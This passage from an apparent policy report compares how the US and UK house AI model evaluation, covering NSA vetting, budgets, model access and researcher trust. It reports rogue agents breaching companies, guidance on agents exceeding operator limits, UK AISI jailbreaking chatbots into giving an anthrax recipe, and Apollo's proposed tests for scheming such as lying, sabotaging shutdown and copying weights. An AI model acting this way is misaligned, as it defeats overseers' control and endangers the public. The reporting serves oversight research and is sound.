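"All the models" also overstates what the classified programme covers. The White House told major developers in August that it would exclude open-weight models, and Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the vetting would concentrate on American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. The open-weight exclusion matters little for Chinese models, which the NSA can download anyway, but it matters for American companies that plan to release weights. Early testing is most useful for their models because nobody can recall the weights after publication, and the exemption gives those companies no reason to offer it through this programme.

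The Semafor columnist was also less worried about the secrecy. He conceded that drug and car regulators do not use secret tests, but argued that AI testing is too immature to certify a model as safe in the way they certify products. In his view, the programme's practical value is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do in cyber attack and defence, which any government would keep private. This defence of secrecy is plausible, but it implies that the programme is more intelligence gathering than safety research, and a critic of security housing would agree with that description.

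### Work beyond hacking

The finished framework kept the order's narrow focus. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) described a programme to test models' hacking abilities, completed weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Those agents raised a different problem, though, because the danger came from the models' own behaviour, without a criminal directing it.

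The NSA has since done some public work on that problem. On 16 October it joined CAISSI, as the centre was by then called, and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents go out of control during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident", the guidance's central term, occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The guidance treats an action as instructed if a hostile user tricked the agent into it, so such attacks fall outside the definition. The examples go beyond hacking to unauthorised financial transactions, contact with outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

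NIST, the NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents as little access as their tasks require, assume that agents will find weaknesses in the controls, rehearse shutting the agents down, and restart training only when senior leaders accept the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want developers to share information about control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Where appropriate, they want developers to tell the public about incidents as early as feasible.

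The NSA put its name to a public document on loss of control, which is evidence against critics' prediction that a security agency would ignore models' own faults. But it is unclear how much the NSA contributed to the content. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the practices to established methods for handling cyber incidents and to CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, and members of a NIST-run consortium gave feedback. The practices cover how to contain a misbehaving agent, while alignment researchers want to know why it misbehaves and how to train one that does not. There is no public sign that the NSA studies those questions or that its benchmark now covers biology or chemistry.

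### CAISSI and the White House

The centre got its latest name because an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Its task is still to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national-security risks, which leaves room for another body to lead the classified ones.

The informal reporting line to the White House could matter more. The two former officials who described it in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The article did not identify the White House office involved, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The article described CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, so an informal line would bypass the department's normal chain of command without any published decision to change it.

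Some people expect the centre to benefit. It is a tiny office with no permanent director, and a direct line to the president's staff could bring it prominence and perhaps money. People who can act on its results might also see them sooner. If CAISI found that an unreleased model could hack into hospital computer systems, a White House official could call the developer that afternoon, whereas a report sent up through NIST and the Commerce Department would take longer.

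Others fear that officials would change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry or the administration. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, objected that the public never hears the reasons for decisions that affect it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, said the role of a government evaluator is unclear because AI companies have been promoting outside firms to check their safety practices.

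The June instruction suggests that White House officials could silence the centre even while it formally answered to the Commerce Department, so its independence was already weak. The new reporting line may therefore affect the choice of tests more than publication, because staff who report to political officials may learn which subjects to avoid without any order. This is only a concern so far, as nobody has documented an altered finding. Nobody has documented a larger budget either.

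The British experience suggests that a safety institute can keep publishing after moving closer to the center of government. UK AISI has been in the Cabinet Office, near the Prime Minister, since July 2026, and it published the Zero Energy results in December. But UK AISI's move was public and formal, and its leaders could continue to publish, whereas CAISSI's staff received an informal request from an administration that had already restricted what they could publish.

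In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its four leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the administration's AI czar; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the consumer-protection and competition regulator; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff.

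Toh took the appointments of Clayton and Michael as evidence that the administration treats model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. But only two of the force's four leaders come from intelligence and defence, and Trump gave it the job of coordinating with consumers, religious groups and companies, which is very different from running tests. The force would count as national-security housing only if Clayton gained control over the evaluations or their release. The Associated Press reported both the force and the centre's new reporting line but did not say they were connected.

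### The six parts of access at each step

The table separates the civilian centre from the NSA process after June 2026, because the two ran side by side.

| Part of access | AI Safety Institute, from August 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 | CAISI/CAISSI, from June 2026 | NSA-led process, from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Two developers' models | Five developers' models by May 2026, plus Chinese open-weight models | No announced change | Leading American closed models above a secret threshold, if the developer volunteers |
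| When | Before and after release | Before and after release | No announced change | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| How deeply | Few public details | Often with reduced safeguards; classified testing possible | No announced change | Unknown |
| By whom | Institute staff, sometimes with UK AISI | CAISI staff and experts from other agencies | The same, with an informal line to the White House reported in November | NSA, Treasury and the civilian cyber-defence agency |
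| Which questions | Safety broadly, including long-term risk | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and competition with China | The same, plus guidance on uncontrolled agents | Cyber capability |
| Right to publish | Joint evaluations of unreleased American models | Assessments of Chinese models; more than 40 evaluations unpublished | Chinese models, methods and guidance; American model reports paused | Benchmarks and thresholds classified |

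The number of participating developers rose while civilians ran the testing, and the pause in reports on American models followed the executive order. The most important unknown is how deeply the NSA can examine a model. Its specialists might find dangers that CAISI would miss, even in a model both had tested. A new developer's participation would be clearer evidence of improved access, because OpenAI, the only company publicly known to have submitted a model for classified testing, had been giving models to the civilian institute since 2024.

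## Comparison across countries: budgets, staff, political survival and models received

The British and American histories each cover one body over time, so the effects of a security mandate are hard to separate from those of other events in the same months. Comparing several institutes at one date, late 2026, avoids that problem, but differences between them may also reflect their countries' wealth, alliances and closeness to the companies that build frontier models.

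The French government launched INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the Prime Minister, steers it together with a directorate of the economy ministry. INESIA coordinates existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer-science institute Inria. Of the six bodies below, it comes closest to national-security housing, though the secretariat shares control with a civilian ministry. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a public agency that promotes information technology. Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside its industry department.

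| Body | Host | Security involvement | Budget | Staff | Legal basis | Unreleased models received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | Security mandate | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About 100 | No statute | Several, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, but not Mythos 5.1 |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Security mandate; the NSA leads a separate classified process | $10 million a year | Uncertain | No statute; a bill is before Congress | Some, but NIST has not named them |
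| INESIA (France) | Several existing public bodies | Defence and security secretariat shares control | Uncertain | Uncertain | No legal entity of its own | Not Mythos Preview in spring 2026; otherwise uncertain |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | No security mandate | Uncertain | Uncertain | AI Act | None confirmed |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology agency | Civilian host | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Not Mythos Preview in spring 2026; otherwise uncertain |
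| Canada's institute | Industry department | Civilian host | C$50 million over five years, promised at its launch | Uncertain | Uncertain | Not Mythos Preview in spring 2026; otherwise uncertain |

An "uncertain" entry does not mean zero or none.

### Whether money followed the security label

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Both bodies have security mandates, so the mandate can't explain the gap. It might still have increased both budgets, and the way to check is to follow each one over time.

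The American budget is the cleaner test of whether a security mandate brings more money, because the centre stayed in the same agency while its name and mandate changed. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. American fiscal years begin in October, so most of the first two budgets went to the AI Safety Institute and the third went to the centre under its security mandate.

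Federal Budget IQ quotes a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law that gives the centre "up to" $10 million, so it could receive less. That money comes within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. Other published figures are somewhat higher, at $11 million in NIST's budget documents and $15 million from IFP, a Washington think tank. The figures may count different things, but all are far below the British budget.

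NIST requested $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, $16 million more than the existing $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, partly to identify national-security threats, and $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models.

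Supporters of the budget claim can point out that NIST's AI work was growing while the same request cut the agency's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. But the request also cut quantum information science by 32%, even though that field matters to national security because a large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption.

The request also set targets for publishing test reports on frontier models. NIST expected to publish 8 in 2027 with the extra money and 4 without it, and from 2029, 12 a year with the money and 5 without it. The administration was therefore asking Congress to pay for public reports from the centre that it had reportedly paused.

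The increase had not arrived by late 2026. Congress had frozen spending at the previous year's level until 11 December, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). The Senate's bill for 2027 would give NIST $1.1 billion, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, includes no figure for the centre.

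The British timing fits the budget claim better. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, reports that the government gave UK AISI £240 million in 2025, the year it renamed the institute, and that the institute's annual budget is about £66 million. But the institute already had substantial funding. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put total government funding for it at £360 million, before the latest increase. If that covers everything since 2023, about £120 million came from outside the 2025 award, probably most of it while the institute still had "safety" in its name.

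The latest increase came in October 2026, when the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* also lists £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in infrastructure. UK AISI's share is about a third of the £350 million total. Funding for model testing therefore grew along with other security spending, which is evidence against the worry that officials would fund everything except testing.

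The security label was probably not the main reason for the October funding. AFP links concern about AI safety to security breaches that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. A government frightened by such events would probably have given its model testers more money whatever it called them.

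Canada's promised funding averages C$10 million a year. That is roughly in the range of America's CAISI, although Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's and its institute has "safety" in its name. National choices made when the institutes were founded seem to explain more of the differences in funding than the institutes' names do.

### Staff and recruitment

UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, recruited from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express. CAISI's staff size is less clear. In its budget request, NIST lists 93 positions for all its AI work and asks for 34 more to expand the centre, including two senior specialists in offensive hacking.

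Pay limits how much extra positions would help. The highest annual salary in the request is about $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people with the necessary expertise could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

One practical argument for security housing is that the NSA already employs hacking specialists, whom CAISI would have to recruit. The argument is weaker for research on alignment or on how AI affects people's beliefs, because an intelligence agency would have to compete with the same companies as CAISI for the same few researchers.

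### Surviving changes of government

UK AISI survived a change of government before "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name. Labour kept the Conservatives' institute after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it seven months later. The American institute, created under President Biden, likewise lasted almost five months under President Trump before his administration removed "Safety" from its name.

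Supporters can reply that both new governments might have closed their institutes if they had been unable to give them a security purpose. This is more plausible for the United States, where the new administration had revoked Biden's AI order and criticised the safety agenda. In Britain, Labour had less reason to close the institute it inherited, which already had developers' cooperation and an international reputation.

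CAISI's security mandate did not protect its directors. Collin Burns took the job in April 2026 and lost it within days. The White House had realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns a week later and resigned in July.

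Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cites an official who indicated that Fall's appointment was temporary from the start, which would make his departure less of a sign of turmoil than Burns's. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while he looked for a permanent one, and the Associated Press reported in November that the post was still vacant. UK AISI also had an interim director for part of 2026, but there is no public sign that ministers removed anybody over past employment.

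Burns's removal also matters for the quality of testing. Few people understand frontier models well without having worked for a company that builds them. An administration that treats that experience as disloyalty or a security risk will have fewer good candidates. Burns was removed from a civilian centre, but an agency that requires security clearances would have more opportunities to exclude people with industry experience.

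### Writing an institute into law

A statute could protect an institute better than a name could. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved the bill in June 2026. FedScoop describes the vote as unanimous.

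Obernolte told the July hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He had proposed an amendment to his own bill for that amount but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would help insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

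Under such a law, a president could still appoint a weak director or order the centre not to publish, but he could not abolish it without Congress. According to MeriTalk, Obernolte wants the centre to be a permanent unit within NIST, so the bill would secure its future while keeping it civilian. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that testing needs security housing to last. The bill has not passed, and it will have to be reintroduced if it is still pending when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Education Week expects sizable Democratic majorities in both chambers, and Lofgren's support suggests that the proposal could survive the change.

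UK AISI has no founding statute, and ministers can reorganise it by administrative decision, as they did when they moved it to the Cabinet Office. The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis of the six, because the AI Act gives it specific tasks. Taking those tasks away would require new EU legislation.

### Which governments received Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of access because many governments wanted the same model at the same time. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and limited it to selected partners, so the company decided which governments could test it. The American export controls came two months later and did not affect the first round of access.

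UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Indian Express. It published its findings six days after the announcement. It could hardly have run and written up a serious evaluation in that time, so it probably had the model before the announcement. The terms of access evidently let it publish an assessment, including the limits of its testing.

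American access is less clear, including when CAISI received Mythos and on what terms. The NSA was already using the model in April, but not necessarily to evaluate its safety. Anthropic said it was in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about Mythos, according to a Politico report summarised in Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*.

Most European authorities had little contact with Anthropic. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how Mythos worked but had not tested it. The EU AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under a code of practice for developers, but the question of whether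 it had received the model went unanswered.

In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Kauno diena's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* reported that the terms were not yet settled, including how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. An agency that connects a company's model to its own networks may reveal information about its defences to that company.

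*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the June export order cut off ENISA, while some early private testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview. ENISA seems to have lost expected access more than access it already had, because Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of negotiation over the type and scope of that access. In September, more than three months after the original offer, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the preview's successor. ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

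A British institute under civilian control received the model before the BSI and ENISA, whose whole job is cybersecurity. INESIA, which a national-security secretariat helps to steer, did not receive it when the British institute did. This is mostly evidence against the claim that developers prefer security bodies.

Within the European Union, Anthropic chose ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, over the AI Office for access to Mythos. ENISA can use the model to find and fix weaknesses and has no power to fine Anthropic, while the AI Office was about to gain that power. This suggests that developers may prefer agencies that defend networks to agencies that regulate AI companies. But ENISA is not an intelligence agency, and the NSA's early use of Mythos shows only that an intelligence agency could get the model as a customer.

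### Other differences between the institutes

The developers' location may matter more than any feature of the institutes. UK AISI and CAISI have agreements mostly with American companies, whose exports the US government can restrict. When Washington eased its June restrictions, it first let Anthropic supply some trusted American firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI but gave it to similar American organisations. CAISI would have this advantage whatever its name or department. INESIA might do better in a comparison based on models from Mistral, a French developer.

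Evaluators' skill matters too, because developers want something in return for access. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI staff used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. They also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said the companies try to fix the problems his team reports and "actually strengthen their system with us". An institute that could not find such problems would have less to offer developers, even if it belonged to an intelligence agency.

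An institute's skill depends partly on its funding and age, so the explanations are hard to separate. According to the OECD, UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that began work in April 2023, almost two years before France launched INESIA. It had already tested Anthropic's models under its old name, so its access to Mythos Preview may have come from relationships it built as a safety institute.

Being a US ally may be necessary for early access to models, but it is clearly not enough. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership alongside Britain and the United States, yet its institute did not receive Mythos Preview for safety testing in the spring. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold unreleased models from UK AISI, despite Britain's alliance with the United States.

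A comparison of only six institutes can provide little evidence. If CAISI also received Mythos Preview for safety testing, then two of the six had it. Six institutes form 15 possible pairs, so if Anthropic had chosen two at random, it would have had a 1 in 15 chance, or about 7%, of picking the two with security mandates. That looks like modest support for the access claim.

But one could reasonably count INESIA as a security institute too. The chance that both recipients would come from that group of three is 3 in 15, or 20%, which is triple the chance when only two institutes are counted. The two institutes with security mandates also had the longest record of testing Anthropic's models, so experience alone could explain the result equally well.

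The institutes aren't independent of each other either. The OECD describes UK AISI as the model for the institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada and France, so similarities between them may come from copying. INESIA could eventually be more informative, because one of the two bodies that oversee it works in national security and the other doesn't. If France gave either body sole control, comparing the models INESIA received before and after the change would give better evidence than comparing countries.

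## What surveys and the conduct of researchers and companies show about trust

Comparing institutes can show which ones received a model, but not why the developer agreed or how many researchers avoided the institute that tested it. Supporters of security housing expect developers to trust a security agency with more access to their models, while critics expect academics to refuse to work with one. Several surveys have asked researchers questions close to the critics' claim. The evidence on developers comes mostly from what companies have done and the reasons they give in public.

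### What AI professionals said about defence work

For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies in spring 2020, and 160 replied. Of the 140 who rated their feelings about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

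The response rate was 4%, so the figures depend heavily on who chose to answer. If people who dislike the department were half as likely as others to reply, the true share with negative views would be more than a third. Aiken and colleagues checked for this effect by leaving mentions of defence and national security out of some invitations, and the response rate did not noticeably change.

Each respondent read about one hypothetical contract, and their willingness to work on it depended a good deal on its purpose. Eighteen of 21 were willing to help predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, but only 8 of 19 were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers. Testing a model's hacking ability falls somewhere between these purposes, because the results can help both defenders and an agency that breaks into foreign networks. Just over 40% of respondents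 said that a defensive application would make them more willing.

The survey question most relevant to housing asked 67 people how they felt about particular government agencies. About half rated NIST, and most of those viewed it favourably, although some cryptographers had stopped trusting it because of its dealings with the NSA. Views of the NSA varied more and were slightly unfavourable overall. A majority also viewed DARPA, which funds speculative research, favourably, even though it is part of the Defense Department. Respondents seem to have judged agencies more by their work than by their parent department. If so, a testing programme under the NSA would put off more of them than one under a defence research agency, but a few dozen ratings are too few to be sure.

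Respondents also named security clearances and limits on publishing as drawbacks of defence work, but less often than discomfort with what the department might do with the results. Clearances bothered the department's supporters more than its critics. Only 6% of those with negative views (one person out of 17) chose them as a drawback, presumably because people who object to the mission rule out the work before they consider clearances. Similarly, 40% of respondents with positive views said that a growing threat from adversaries would make them more willing to do defence work, against 9% of those with negative views. These figures suggest that a security framing may not win over sceptical researchers.

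In one survey, more than three-quarters of respondents trusted academia to develop AI in the public interest, while only a minority trusted the US military. A 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences also found high trust in scientific organisations and low trust in national militaries. They overwhelmingly opposed their peers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, particularly logistics.

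RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. According to Executive Gov (2022), at least a third of the engineers at three large software companies felt uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. In every group surveyed, more than 66% regarded cyber-attacks as a critical threat to the United States. An agency recruiting people to test hacking ability therefore starts with more sympathy than one recruiting them to build weapons.

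### Whether attitudes have changed

Most of the people in the CSET and RAND surveys worked in industry, whereas the critics' claim concerns academics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that group, since 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. In June and July 2024 the researchers invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, again about 4% of those invited. When asked how government funding for AI should change, respondents clearly favoured health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI.

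Asked in an open question what worried them most, 10.6% of respondents named malicious use, 4% named alignment and control, and 0.2% named geopolitics. Malicious use, the most common worry in the survey, is something both UK AISI and CAISI test for. Few respondents named the international rivalry that some politicians cite to justify such tests. A majority also thought that the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and most wanted advanced models to be open-source. A researcher with both views has reason to dislike both voluntary testing, which depends on companies' goodwill, and classified testing.

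These answers don't show whether attitudes have changed, because the questions differ from those asked in 2019 and 2020. O'Donovan and colleagues also finished their fieldwork before either institute changed its name and before the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. The relevant surveys from 2026 covered other groups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports answers from more than 100 national-security practitioners surveyed between April and July. Of these, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the United States, but machine-learning lecturers may have very different concerns.

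Researchers' attitudes could have moved either way since then. AI agents' attacks on real companies in 2026 may have made security work seem more worthwhile, but the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk may have made the Defense Department seem a worse partner.

### Refusals, grants and jobs

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), two members of the Quebec AI institute Mila, urge colleagues to turn down military money even for basic research, because it draws universities into weapons development. They cite a 2018 campaign at Google in which thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to develop image recognition for military drones. Several employees resigned, and Google did not renew the contract.

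Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia are concerned with weapons and, to a lesser extent, surveillance. The campaigns they recommend oppose autonomous weapons and companies' contracts with armed forces, and none targets an institute that tests models for danger. They suggest government funding for civilian science as an alternative to military money. A UK AISI grant would seem to qualify, but an NSA grant would not. Researchers who share their view care more about which agency hosts a testing programme than about whether its mandate mentions security.

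They also give reasons to be careful about using conduct to measure trust. They cite an estimate that the Defense Department provided 95% of US federal funding for AI in 2023, and note that early-career researchers have less freedom to refuse such funding than tenured professors. A young academic may therefore take defence money without trusting the department.

Grants from UK AISI are a better sign of willingness, since British academics have other sources of money. At least 60 teams have accepted support from the institute's Alignment Project since the renaming in February 2025. But the list of winners doesn't show who decided not to apply. Comparing applicant numbers before and after the renaming would help only a little, because the institute's earlier grants were smaller and covered a different subject.

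Recruitment also provides little evidence. UK AISI has hired from both universities and intelligence agencies, so its security ties have not stopped academics from joining. CAISI has lost staff, but low pay, political turmoil and the pause in publishing could each explain the departures just as well as objections to security work.

Rules about nationality and past employment exclude people who want to help, as Collin Burns's removal from CAISI showed. With few exceptions, only American citizens can get a US security clearance, and 81% of the respondents who told Aiken and colleagues their citizenship were American. Requiring a clearance would therefore exclude up to 19% of them, slightly less than the share who felt negative about defence work. If citizenship and attitude are unrelated and everyone with neutral views would accept a job, about 62% of these professionals would be both willing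 and eligible.

The loss would be larger across the field as a whole. Only a quarter of the researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked were in the United States. The other three-quarters can criticize an American institute's published methods whether or not they could ever work there. If the institute classified its methods, it would lose most of these critics, even if no one signed a letter of protest.

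### Scheming tests for defence users

Apollo Research is an independent organisation that tests AI models for *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend. Alignment researchers worry a great deal about scheming, and critics expect security agencies to neglect subjects like it. In October 2025, Pistillo and Stix of Apollo tried to persuade the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to take up scheming in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*.

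They did so by putting it in the department's own terms. The department already requires AI systems to be *reliable*, which its testing guidebook defines as dependably doing what they are designed to do and not doing "undesirable things". It also requires them to be *governable*, meaning that people can switch them off if they misbehave. Pistillo and Stix argue that a scheming model fails both requirements, because it might deliberately do badly in a test or sabotage the mechanism that shuts it down.

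They concede that no test can show that a model is reliable, so they propose something like a background check that looks for signs of unreliability. Evaluators would test for at least eight behaviours, including lying, sabotage and attempts by a model to copy its own weights to another computer. They would also attack the agency's controls to find out whether those would hold against a model trying to escape them. The agency would write down in advance the results it expected. It would test in a controlled setting, then in realistic conditions, at first with low stakes and unclassified information. If the model did anything worrying, the agency would send it back.

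The memorandum is good evidence that some independent researchers will adopt a security framing without giving up their subject. However, it is one organisation's advice and recommends the kind of test in which Apollo specialises. It also does not commit anyone to accept classified work, which critics expect academics to refuse.

The security framing also changes what counts as good behaviour in a model. Pistillo and Stix say a model can be misaligned with its users, who may be government officials, as well as with its developer. They note that a model may follow its developer's principles and still conflict with an agency's wish to use it for intelligence gathering, cyber-attacks or weapons research. One of their eight behaviours is *covert whistleblowing*, in which a model secretly reports information without telling its user. A defence official would call that a leak, but a researcher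 worried about unlawful surveillance might want to know more before calling it a fault. So staff in a security-housed programme could study scheming thoroughly and still disagree with outside researchers about which results are alarming.

### Developers' reasons for sharing

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototype frontier AI systems, including some for use in war. Google had left Project Maven seven years earlier under pressure from its staff. The contracts show that developers are willing to work closely with a defense department that pays them, but a developer can sell a system without opening it to evaluators.

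The dates give little support to the idea that defence ties lead to testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to civilian testing in August 2024, almost a year before these defence contracts. Google and xAI got their contracts first but signed with CAISI about ten months later, shortly after the alarm over Mythos. Microsoft signed with CAISI at the same time as Google and xAI, without one of these contracts.

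A better argument for a defence host is that it can pay for access. Pistillo and Stix recommend that the department write tests for scheming into its prototype contracts and award the larger production contract only to a company whose model completes them. CAISI, with $10 million a year, has no comparable contract to offer. But the method would reach only companies that want defence work, and the department would be testing the versions built for it, which developers may have trained further on the department's data.

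The same dependence on contracts can also drive a developer away. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept its limits on Claude's military use even though it stood to lose a $200 million contract. This suggests that a developer may worry more about what the host will do with a model than about leaks, though it doesn't show that Anthropic would refuse to let a defence agency test one.

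A company that refuses some military uses of its AI may lose little public support. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters in March and found that nearly half sided with Anthropic and that a plurality supported companies' freedom to set limits on military use. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults during the dispute, and the title of its publication, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), indicates a similar result.

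Developers' statements suggest that government testing gives them both early warning of flaws and evidence they can cite publicly. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, for example, Anthropic pointed to the testers' findings to defend its safeguards.

An evaluator that classifies its findings could report flaws to the developer but could not publicly vouch for the model. Housing the evaluator in a national-security agency would therefore remove one benefit developers get from sharing their models. Secrecy could also attract the developers whose models did worst, since they might prefer that the results not be published.

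Companies have an interest in sounding cooperative, so their accounts deserve some skepticism. Anthropic published its description of its work with CAISI as the government was lifting the export controls, when criticizing officials might have been far riskier than praising them. OpenAI's conduct is slightly better evidence. It is the only company known to have used the NSA-led process, yet it had also called for a stronger CAISI.

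### What no survey has asked

None of these surveys included a question about whether researchers would work with, advise or believe an AI model evaluator controlled by a security agency. Aiken and colleagues' agency ratings measure general feelings about the NSA and NIST. Their questions about projects concern military funding, which many people would regard differently from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

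Their experiment would be easy to adapt. Each respondent could read one of four versions of the same testing job, with the host (NIST or the NSA) and the right to publish (yes or no) varied at random. If 60% would accept the job under one version and 45% under another, a survey would need about 170 people per version, or 680 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2020 experiment had 118 people spread over five versions. At a response rate of 4%, researchers would have to send about 17,000 invitations, a sixth of the number that O'Donovan and colleagues sent.

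Such a survey could separate objections to the agency from objections to secrecy, which critics usually make together. If academics refused to work with the NSA even with a right to publish, the agency itself would be the obstacle. If they agreed to work with the NSA when they could publish, but refused to work with NIST when they could not, secrecy would be the obstacle, and a government could remove it without moving the programme.

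## Precedents in cryptography and cyber-threat sharing

American researchers and companies have had to decide before whether to cooperate with security agencies. From the 1970s, the NSA tried to influence public research on cryptography, the science of codes, and a 2015 law encouraged companies to give the government data about cyber-attacks. These cases show how people responded, though neither involved anything quite like handing over an unreleased AI model.

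### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a trapdoor

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from numbers that nobody else can guess. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns one secret number into a long stream of numbers for making keys. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read most of what they protect. The NSA contributed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, to a federal standard that NIST published in 2006.

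The generator used two public constants, P and Q. At each step it combined its current secret with Q to produce an output, and with P to produce the next secret. With randomly chosen constants, a person who saw the output would learn nothing useful. But somebody who chose Q first and computed P from it with a private number d could turn any output into the generator's next secret.

The real generator did its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve. A toy version can use powers instead, keeping only the remainder after division by 23:

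- The designer picks Q = 5 and d = 3, and publishes P = 5³ = 125, which leaves 10.
- A user's generator holds the secret 7. Its output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and its next secret is 10⁷, which leaves 14.
- The designer sees the 17 and computes 17³, which also leaves 14. From then on the designer can predict every output.

At realistic sizes nobody can calculate d from P and Q, so users can't tell whether the designer knows it. The real generator also withheld part of each output. Its smallest version withheld 16 bits, which left the designer about 65,000 possibilities, few enough for a computer to try easily. Withholding many more bits would have made the search impractical.

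### The warnings that NIST set aside

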